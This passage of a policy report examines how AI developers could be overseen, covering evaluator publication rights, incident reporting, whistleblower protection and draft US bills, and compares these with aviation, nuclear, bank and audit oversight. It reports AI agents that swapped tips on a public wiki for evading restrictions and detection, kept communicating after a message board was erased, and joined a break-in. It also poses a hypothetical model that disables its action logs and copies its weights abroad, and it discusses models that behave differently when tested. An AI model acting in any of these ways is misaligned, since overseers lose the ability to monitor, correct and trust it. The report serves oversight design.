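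An oversight law could make this normal practice. It could give the developer ten working days to submit corrections with evidence, let the overseer decide which to accept, and require the overseer to keep every draft in case a regulator wants to compare them.

### The dispute over publication

Publication terms have long varied. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, asked developers which of several arrangements they used. The most open allows evaluators to publish without the company's approval once the model is released, while the most restrictive has the company review the report and publish it itself.

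On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Anthropic could black out only passages that were sensitive for security, legal or commercial reasons, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026). Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

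Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were privately asking for strict editorial control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch embedded teams, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had meanwhile signed an open letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

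Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

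The companies' later statements are more specific. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic promises that "METR will publish the results of its risk assessments," but adds that "we can’t publicly share all the information relevant to our safety work". Some of that information would help attackers, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive.

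Anthropic has some reason to be more careful with a firm it doesn't know, but its rule gives it the most control over the evaluators with the least bargaining power. If the rule covers Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, a firm that also earns money by promoting Anthropic's products would need Anthropic's approval to criticise them.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces many of the terms. OpenAI says it aims to "balance deep access with security, confidentiality, oversight, and the independence and integrity of assessments".

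Apollo, which studies deception by AI models, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are good, and better than those in the contract Reuters saw, which bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

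Apollo accepted a more worrying restriction on interviews. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Under such a rule, METR might have been unable to report the agents' message boards from May, which it knew about only from interviews.

Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks, but it cannot make public its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally, a group that includes the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. thezvi credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible partners, but points out that none of the four partners will check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn argue that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide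 what it wants to.

Developers can evidently tolerate more independence than this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of their internal use of AI in early 2026, and METR thanks them in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) for allowing more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations.

### Letting a third party decide on redactions

An opinion article in Financial Express proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise, rather than the developer or the evaluator, decide what to redact from the public version for security reasons. The developer could first challenge errors, supply more evidence and identify anything whose release would create a credible security risk. The evaluator's conclusion would stand, and the record would include the reasons for the redactions and any material disagreement.

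Suppose an evaluator finds that a model will give instructions for growing a virus if the user splits the request in a particular way. The reviewer would remove the description of how to split the request, but the public would still learn that the safeguard had failed, how often it failed in testing, and that the company disputed the failure rate.

The proposal covers only security, while the autumn dispute was largely about trade secrets. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the intellectual property developers regard as crucial can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, a training technique that teaches a model to hide its reasoning is both a trade secret and the cause of the danger. A reviewer would therefore have to rule on commercial secrets too, perhaps by asking whether a competitor could copy something valuable from the passage.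 Judges make similar decisions when companies ask them to seal court documents.

The reviewer would also need a deadline, or a company could contest every page until after it had released the model. Someone also has to decide who writes the summary that most people will read. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that from January 2028 Illinois will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish summaries of their outside audits. A company that writes its own summary can leave out the worst finding without redacting anything in the audit itself.

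### Reporting incidents

Some findings can't wait for an audit report. On 4 September 2026, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers had rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents had used the wiki to swap tips for evading restrictions and detection. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had kept quiet about the episode for weeks. The company acknowledged this the day after the researchers published, and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour by agents.

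Senator Richard Blumenthal then asked OpenAI for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and done something unauthorised. A regulator with a working reporting rule would already have had this list. In his letter, he cited an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and asked whether the company had withheld information from METR and Redwood (Blumenthal, 2026).

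What developers must report depends largely on how the law defines an incident. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the California and New York definitions require actual harm in some cases, but cover a model that deceives its developer to evade controls. The June draft of the Great American AI Act did not require harm, but it left out deception. The FRONTIER Act that followed it lists four kinds of critical incident, three of which do not require harm. A good definition would cover unauthorised access to outside systems and attempts to evade monitoring, whether or not they cause harm.

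It would also cover near misses inside the company. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's agents had been using an internal message board since 12 May, that the company erased it in early July, and that the agents found another way to communicate three days later. A regulator would have wanted to know how quickly the agents resumed communicating before OpenAI continued its tests.

A short reporting deadline achieves little if the people who know about an incident don't tell those who file the reports. The law could count the deadline from when anyone responsible for the system learns of the incident. That would produce more reports, many of them trivial, so a regulator might ask for immediate notice only of escapes and attempts to evade monitoring, and accept a monthly log of the rest.

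Companies should also have to preserve the evidence after they report. Fortune (2026) asks why OpenAI failed to keep about 10% of its agents' activity logs, and argues for a regulator that can investigate such incidents and compel companies to hand over evidence.

### Protecting staff who speak to overseers

Reporting rules often depend on employees who are willing to contradict their managers, and American proposals differ greatly in how they protect those employees. Anthropic's draft bill, described below, would require developers to protect whistleblowers. The June House draft protected employees who raised concerns about AI, according to *Free to Build* (aicentral, 2026), but the FRONTIER Act introduced in July does not. A separate 2025 Senate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect people who report dangers to regulators, to Congress or within the company. It does not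 list private evaluators among those recipients, although they may be the outsiders whom staff see most often.

A law should state that staff may speak to the overseer, whether public or private, and void any contract term that forbids it. It should protect employees and contractors from losing their jobs or shares for doing so. If a company dismisses someone soon after they speak to an overseer, the company should have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. American law already puts a similar burden on public companies that dismiss people for reporting fraud.

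Tribunals would also need to decide cases quickly, because a researcher who wins after three years has lost three years' work in a field that changes every month. A tribunal could order the company to keep paying the person until it decides. These protections would not cover an employee who gave a model's weights to a competitor or posted a working attack online. Evaluators would also need to hold interviews in private, which they couldn't do if a developer's staff watched them all day.

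### The export controls of June 2026

A warning from staff or evaluators helps only if someone has the authority to act on it. In June 2026 the American government wanted to restrict two models but had no law designed for the purpose.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic blocked everyone, including Americans, rather than risk breaking the rule, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the government had effectively shut down major models "without any public explanation". Weeks of talks followed, and Anthropic added safeguards against hacking. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access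 the next day.

Officials may well have been right to worry about the models' hacking skills. But an export law controls who receives a technology, and a model that can break into banks is just as dangerous when an American criminal uses it. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reports Representative Ted Lieu's remark that the department had resorted to the law "awkwardly" (translated). Anthropic had no published test for what would get the models back online, and the public could not judge whether the new safeguards addressed the original concern.

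OpenAI had a similar experience without a formal order. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, first limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners, then released it widely on 9 July after what the company called a green light from government leaders. Two days later, during a test inside OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol was taking part in the Hugging Face break-in. The government had negotiated over the model's release, but the danger that month came from how OpenAI tested its models.

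David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, opposes giving an agency the power to approve models. He warns that "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences, would create long queues and put the US at a disadvantage against China (Fortune, 2026). A regulator with too few testers could cause delays. But Anthropic's models were offline for almost three weeks even though no such agency existed, and a procedure with a published standard and a deadline might have taken less time.

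### Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act

In an essay that same June, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous releases, and Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside it. By October the company had turned the proposal into a draft bill, the AEGIS Act, and was privately showing it to members of Congress. Politico revealed this on 16 October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

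Anthropic's June framework would cover only companies that train very large models, Baker Botts explains, and only if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Under the bill, developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, and tell the Commerce Department about major incidents. A dangerous finding would then pass through these steps:

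1. Outside evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its models. The developer may pay them, provided the payment does not depend on the result.
2. An evaluator who identifies an "imminent enumerated risk" must report it to the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
3. The department decides whether the model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control.
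4. If so, the department can ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.

The department could not suspend a model on its own, and no other federal body could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use. The bill would also override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

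A court order has advantages after June. A judge would hear both sides and give reasons, which makes it harder for an administration to punish a company it dislikes. American judges can also issue temporary orders within a day. But proving an imminent catastrophe would be difficult, because the department would have to use records that mostly belong to the developer. And since the 72-hour reporting period starts when the assessment ends, an evaluator who found the danger in the first week of a six-week assessment could lawfully wait five weeks to report it.

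The threshold uses figures copied from California's SB 53, where they help determine which risks a developer must assess and disclose. In the AEGIS Act, they determine when the government may intervene, so a high figure protects the developer much more. The July break-in would not have come close to meeting the threshold. In his September essay, Amodei warned against dismissing the break-in just because it did little damage, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. A court might not consider a danger 6 to 12 months away imminent.

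Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, objected to what he called an enormously high bar for government action, and to wording that seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous deployments. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi doubts that the bill would be clearly better than no federal law, given how much state law it would override.

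Anthropic's spokesperson answered that the bill follows the June framework and would give the government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". In a long reply to Calvin, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, but rejected the broader charge that the company puts its own interests first. He pointed out that he had publicly called for a power to block models in June, when few people supported one, and that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one California passed.

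His reply does not settle the question of state law. In June, Anthropic said Congress should override state laws only with a law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A bill that copies the framework would meet that condition even if a state's rules were stricter than the bill.

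### Who could stop a model

The table compares the AEGIS Act with the main alternatives, including the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would make release conditional on taking part in government tests, with steep daily fines for developers that don't comply.

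| Law or proposal | Who can stop a model | On what grounds | What they can stop | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | A systemic risk or a breach of the Act | A model on the European market | EU AI Act |
| AEGIS Act | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Release or use | Reuters |
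| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophe | The model | U.S. House of Representatives |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal government | Serious and immediate danger | The model | Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | The developer has not won approval | Release | Hashim and colleagues |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | The developer has not taken part in testing | Release | Biometric Update |
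| British business committee's plan | New statutory regulator | High or uncontrollable risk | Training, testing, deployment or a running service | SCL |

Most of the American proposals cover shutdowns in much more detail than milder orders, although an overseer will more often want a company to repair a test environment, restore a monitoring system or keep a model away from sensitive files. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act comes closer to covering such orders. Mandiner reports that it would have companies prepare responses ranging from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown. A regulator whose only options are a shutdown and a letter will usually send the letter. Small fines would not solve this problem either. The Washington Examiner reports that the June House draft set a penalty of $1 million per violation, which a company with billions in revenue could treat as a cost of doing business.

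### One finding under four designs

A hypothetical case shows why these rules matter. An evaluator is examining a model that a developer uses only internally, to write code. On 1 March she discovers that in 6 of 400 test runs the model switched off the software that logs its actions. She then finds that it also did this twice in the company's real work. Nobody has been harmed. The engineers promise a fix within a month and want to keep using the model until then, but she thinks they should stop at once.

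If she is a voluntary auditor under the AI Accord, she tells the company's safety team and the board committee, which next meets on 20 March. The Accord has no provision for reporting her finding to anyone else.

If she is a licensed verifier under the July text of the FRONTIER Act and previously judged the company's monitoring adequate, she must report within seven days that she no longer considers it adequate. The Commerce Department therefore knows by 8 March and can order another assessment. The secretary can suspend the model only if a catastrophe is imminent, and two gaps in a log are not enough to show that.

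Under the AEGIS Act, she finishes her assessment on 31 March. The bill lists evasion of the developer's control as a cause, but the 72-hour rule does not apply because she can't honestly say that the model is about to kill 50 people. The company might have to report the two real cases as an incident, depending on the final definition.

Under the SAFE AI Act, she works for the government, so the government knows on 1 March. The regulator could stop the model that day if it considered the danger serious and immediate. That standard leaves more room for judgement than a count of casualties.

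| Design | When the government learns | When the public learns | Who can stop the model on this evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary auditor | When the company chooses to tell it | When the company, or her contract, allows | The company |
| Licensed verifier | By 8 March | When a redacted report appears, perhaps months later | The company |
| AEGIS Act | After 31 March, unless the company reports an incident first | No fixed date | The company |
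| SAFE AI Act | 1 March | When the regulator publishes | The company, or the regulator if it finds a serious and immediate danger |

Suppose the company keeps using the model, and on 10 March the model switches off the logs again and copies its own weights to a server abroad. The verifier has to alert the commerce secretary by 13 March, and the secretary can suspend the model. The evaluator under the AEGIS Act can end her assessment early and report at once, and a judge might order a halt a day or two later. The government's own evaluator can get an order on 10 March. The voluntary auditor still has to persuade the company. Even the fastest of these orders would come after the weights were copied, so it would stop only the copy on the company's computers.

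## Testing a design against aviation, nuclear power, banking and company audit

Three of those four designs are still only proposals, and companies are still hiring auditors for the fourth. Other industries have decades of experience with outsiders who check a company's own safety or risk work, and official inquiries have explained some of the worst failures. Designers can compare a proposal with those failures before anyone relies on it.

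### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new airliners, but it lets manufacturers do much of the checking. At Boeing, employees called authorised representatives checked on the FAA's behalf whether the company's designs met the agency's rules, while Boeing still paid and managed them. An FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw about 1,500 of these representatives.

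The 737 MAX, a new version of a 1967 design, had larger engines that made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019, bad sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, and the pilots could not recover. The crashes killed all 346 people on board.

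*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee after an 18-month investigation, found that in 2013 Boeing planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing system to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. An authorised representative agreed to the plan. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and about MCAS activating repeatedly, both of which contributed to the crashes. He did not tell the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design enough. A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, while federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four, and he called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not disclose the result, and no rule required it to.

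The House Transportation Committee, then led by Democrats, reported that FAA managers sometimes overruled their technical experts in Boeing's favour. In a draft FAA staff survey, 49% of respondents did not expect the agency to address safety concerns, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason why employees don't report them. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, then led by a Republican, found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was recertifying the aircraft after both crashes.

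In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, told the FAA to approve the individuals who act on its behalf, and banned managers from interfering with them. Two months later the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* made 14 further recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them. The Office of Inspector General still thought it unclear whether the agency could spot the next serious problem at Boeing.

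In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the plane without the bolts meant to hold it in place. Investigators blamed Boeing and criticised the FAA's oversight of its production. The FAA had again missed a problem inside the same company, though this one was a manufacturing fault and so doesn't show that the certification reforms failed. In 2019 the FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and in September 2025 it began letting the company issue some of them again.

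Delegation can work, and the FAA had an excellent safety record before the MAX. But delegation becomes dangerous when the company decides what is new enough for the regulator to examine. Boeing presented MCAS as a small addition to an old system. Several existing laws would likewise let an AI developer describe a month of further training as an immaterial change. The overseer should therefore have the right to classify changes itself. Anyone inside the company who checks safety on the overseer's behalf should report to the overseer and to a manager at the same time. The overseer should also record in writing each time its own managers overrule its specialists, since a run of decisions in one company's favour is an early sign of capture.

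### Inspectors who work at the nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed its own staff at power plants since 1978. These resident inspectors are the closest existing equivalent to embedded evaluators at an AI developer. The NRC says it has about 150, including some at fuel factories and construction sites, with at least two at each power plant. They visit control rooms, read operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and ask plant staff about safety concerns. They sometimes come at night or at weekends.

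Their access is defined much more clearly than the "employee-like" access that AI companies have promised. The federal regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, gives inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees" once they have shown identification and met the site's security and radiation rules. The plant's owner must also provide an office, with a suggested size of 250 square feet.

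Inspectors come from the navy's nuclear programme, the nuclear industry or university. They study the regulations and learn how to check compliance independently, then a board of at least three examiners tests how they would handle situations at a plant. Every three years they take a refresher course on their type of reactor. An inspector can stay at one plant for no more than seven years, must disclose earlier relationships with its staff, and is discouraged from attending social events with them. Inspectors also sometimes work at other sites to stay objective.

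Congress doubted at first that one resident inspector could know enough about a whole nuclear plant, or stay objective after years of daily contact with its staff. *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program* (Greher, Thompson and Slider, 1980) explained that specialists from regional offices would cover the gaps in a resident's knowledge, and that a second inspector was the best protection against lost objectivity. The NRC had expected full-time residents to more than double the hours its staff spent on site, for 30% more money. But filling the posts quickly used up its pool of experienced inspectors and left regional offices short. An AI institute that sent its best evaluators to sit inside five companies would face the same shortage.

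Greher and colleagues also noted that plant operators welcomed the residents but would not say that they improved safety. Nearly half a century later, there is still little evidence either way. Every American plant has resident inspectors, so nobody can compare plants with and without them. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, instead compared experienced inspectors with inexperienced ones, and found that doubling an inspector's experience raised plant staff's emergency training scores by 0.3 percentage points. They equate this with about $1.2 billion a year in avoided revenue losses across the industry, which is a large sum to derive from such a small change in scores. They also found that the NRC tends to send its less experienced inspectors to plants far from its regional offices, where its other staff are least able to help.

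On 25 March 2026 the NRC voted for the biggest changes to its inspections since 2000. Together with changes made in 2025, they cut routine inspection hours by 38%. A typical two-reactor site had been getting about 2,000 hours a year. The table lists some of the main changes, as described in Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

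| Inspection | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | At least two at each plant | At least two at each plant |
| Engineering | About 280 hours a year | 175 hours every three years |
| How the plant finds and fixes its own problems | Four inspectors every two years | Two inspectors every three years |
| Cybersecurity | Every two years | Every three years |
| Mock attacks on the plant | The NRC runs them | After the current three-year cycle, the plant runs them and the NRC watches |

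The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) sets out the staff's case for the cuts. Over 25 years, the number of events that could have led to a serious accident fell by about 60%, and emergency shutdowns roughly halved. This is good evidence that plants have become safer, although the staff made their case after President Trump ordered the agency to reduce "unnecessary burdens" on plants.

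It is harder to say whether safer plants need less inspection. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told colleagues that inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency planning turn up few problems because the companies now manage these areas well. But an NRC employee told CNN that "we have found stuff the plants did not find" (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency*). Groom may be right that companies manage these areas well, but they may do so partly because they expect inspections. Inspectors also miss violations, and Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, had to allow for undetected ones when studying more than a thousand NRC inspections.

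The NRC will also find it harder to tell whether the cuts were a mistake, because in the same vote it raised the threshold for recording minor problems. The number of recorded findings will fall even if the plants get no safer. The NRC has ordered its staff to review the combined effect of the changes within about two years after new safety rules take effect.

GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a net loss of about 500 staff in two years. Congress had given it special powers in 2024 to hire quickly and pay more, but it had used neither and had only paid $335,000 in bonuses to 18 people. Bradley Crowell, one of its five commissioners, told senators that the agency was losing its most experienced people, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*.

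An AI overseer should guard against treating a run of clean reports as a reason to stop looking. A law could set a minimum level of inspection that good results cannot reduce, and require the overseer to keep counting findings the old way for a few years after it adopts a new method. The law should also make the overseer publish how many experienced evaluators it has lost, because special pay powers are useless if managers don't use them.

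### The bank supervisors who acted too late

US bank supervisors have more power than almost any overseer proposed for AI. The Federal Reserve's examiners monitor large banks year-round, read their confidential records and can order changes. They don't need the banks' permission or repeat business. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) still failed under their supervision in March 2023.

The bank had tripled in size in two years, to more than $200 billion, by taking deposits from technology companies. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March they withdrew more than $40 billion. Regulators closed the bank the next morning.

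In a review published seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement", but also said that its own supervisors had "failed to take forceful enough action". They had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and they did not do enough to make it fix the weaknesses they found. When SVB failed, it had 31 open warnings from supervisors, three times the average for similar banks, according to RegReport's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

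In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners saw weaknesses in how SVB handled interest-rate risk, which later destroyed the bank, but they did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. They were planning to lower its rating for that risk when the bank collapsed. The review partly blamed a 2018 law that relaxed the rules for banks of SVB's size, and a change in the Federal Reserve's own approach that led supervisors to gather more evidence before they acted.

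A body that reviews its own failure has a reason to blame the law or earlier leaders. The Federal Reserve made its review easier to check by publishing more than two dozen confidential documents with it, including letters to the bank and examination results. After a serious incident, an AI overseer should have to publish such documents too, with dangerous technical details removed, and someone else should write the review.

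Of these cases, SVB casts the most doubt on the idea that access and legal powers are enough. Its supervisors had both, but there was no point at which they had to act. An AI overseer could attach a deadline to every important finding. If a developer missed it, a restriction would follow automatically, such as a ban on starting a larger training run, unless a named official signed a public statement of reasons for waiting. Deadlines should apply only to important findings, because among 31 open warnings it is easy to lose sight of the one or two that could bring down the bank.

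Anyone assessing an existing overseer can ask for the number of open findings at each developer and the age of the oldest. If both are rising while the developer grows quickly, the overseer is probably repeating the Federal Reserve's mistake.

### The board that inspects company auditors

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts from its shareholders. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Andersen had earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms.

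Companies still choose and pay their auditors. The PCAOB, a private nonprofit that the SEC supervises, gets most of its money from a compulsory levy on listed companies. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers, and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

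*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (Defond and Lennox, 2017) tested whether inspections changed how auditors assessed internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. When inspectors reported more deficiencies at an audit firm, the firm went on to tell more of its clients that their controls were inadequate, even though auditors often object that what inspectors call a deficiency is just a difference in professional judgement. The increase matters because auditors had increasingly been approving the controls of companies whose accounts later proved wrong.

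Some governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect audit firms in their countries. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect did better work than those it could not. Other differences between countries may explain part of the gap, because governments did not choose their policies at random.

In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) used the fact that inspections began at different times for different companies to study their effect. Investors reacted more strongly to news about a company's earnings after inspections began, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. That trust is valuable, but it does not prove that the figures were better.

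The PCAOB's own results are less encouraging, because inadequate audit evidence remains common after two decades of inspections. Its inspectors found that the auditor lacked enough evidence in 29% of the audits they examined in 2020, 40% in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These figures overstate the problem across the industry because inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits. A poor audit also doesn't mean the accounts are wrong. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024.

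KPMG hired people from the PCAOB, and some of KPMG's senior staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors were going to examine. This let them review the work first and improve the firm's results. KPMG agreed in 2019 to pay the SEC $50 million. An AI overseer should let very few people see its test plans, and should change the plans when one of those people leaves to join a developer.

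Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. Evidence on the PCAOB gives this idea some support, as does the Gujarat experiment, where repeat measurements helped keep pollution auditors honest. Inspection improves a system in which clients choose their auditors, but the conflict of interest remains. A designer should look at how often inspectors find the same fault at the same audit firm, and whether the firm ever loses work because of it. If it never does, auditors may come to treat poor inspection results as a normal part of doing business.

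### Where the comparison with AI fails

The United States has about 95 nuclear reactors and thousands of listed companies, but only about five frontier developers. Oversight is easier in some ways when there are many plants or companies to oversee. The Federal Reserve could see that 31 open warnings was a lot because it had similar banks to compare with SVB. The NRC can move an inspector to another plant after seven years, while an AI evaluator who moved every few years would soon know the secrets of every major developer. Researchers could measure the effect of audit inspections because the inspections reached many companies at different times. Nobody will be able to do that for AI with only five developers, so an overseer will have to test itself in other ways, such as checking whether it finds planted faults.

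Inspectors in the other industries also have settled standards to check against. A company's accounts have to follow accounting rules, and a nuclear plant has to meet the terms of its licence. AI has no such standard, so an evaluator often has to choose one as well as apply it. Developers can then dismiss an unwelcome finding as a matter of opinion. Auditors do the same, but developers have better reason to. A settled standard would not solve everything, though. Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification of the 737 MAX complied with the rules.

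The nuclear industry's 25 years of data on near misses give the NRC some basis for inspecting less. AI companies have no comparable record. Compulsory incident reports could start one, but they would take years to show a reliable trend, and the models would change completely in the meantime.

That speed is the third difference. A resident inspector can learn a reactor and use that knowledge for seven years, whereas AISI already has to replace its newest simulated network. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend checking a developer's management and safety culture at regular intervals, doing a new review after each major release or serious incident, and using software to monitor whatever changes daily. SVB is the most useful comparison because the bank also outgrew its supervisors' understanding of it, though over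 two years rather than two months.

AI is easier to check than an aircraft or a bank in one respect, because an evaluator can run the same test on an exact copy of a model hundreds of times, at little cost and without hurting anyone. But repetition helps much less if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently than it would in ordinary use. A reactor or a balance sheet can't detect an inspection and respond to it, although the people responsible for it can.

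The car industry offers a better comparison. For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests because their software recognised the test and turned up the pollution controls until it was over. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by driving some of the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, and in 2015 the company admitted what it had done. Volkswagen's engineers had written the software on purpose, so investigators could find documents and witnesses. A model might learn to behave well in tests without anyone intending it, and investigators would then find no one who had planned it. An overseer would have to study the model in ordinary use, as the researchers did with the cars, through logs of the work it does for the company's own staff.
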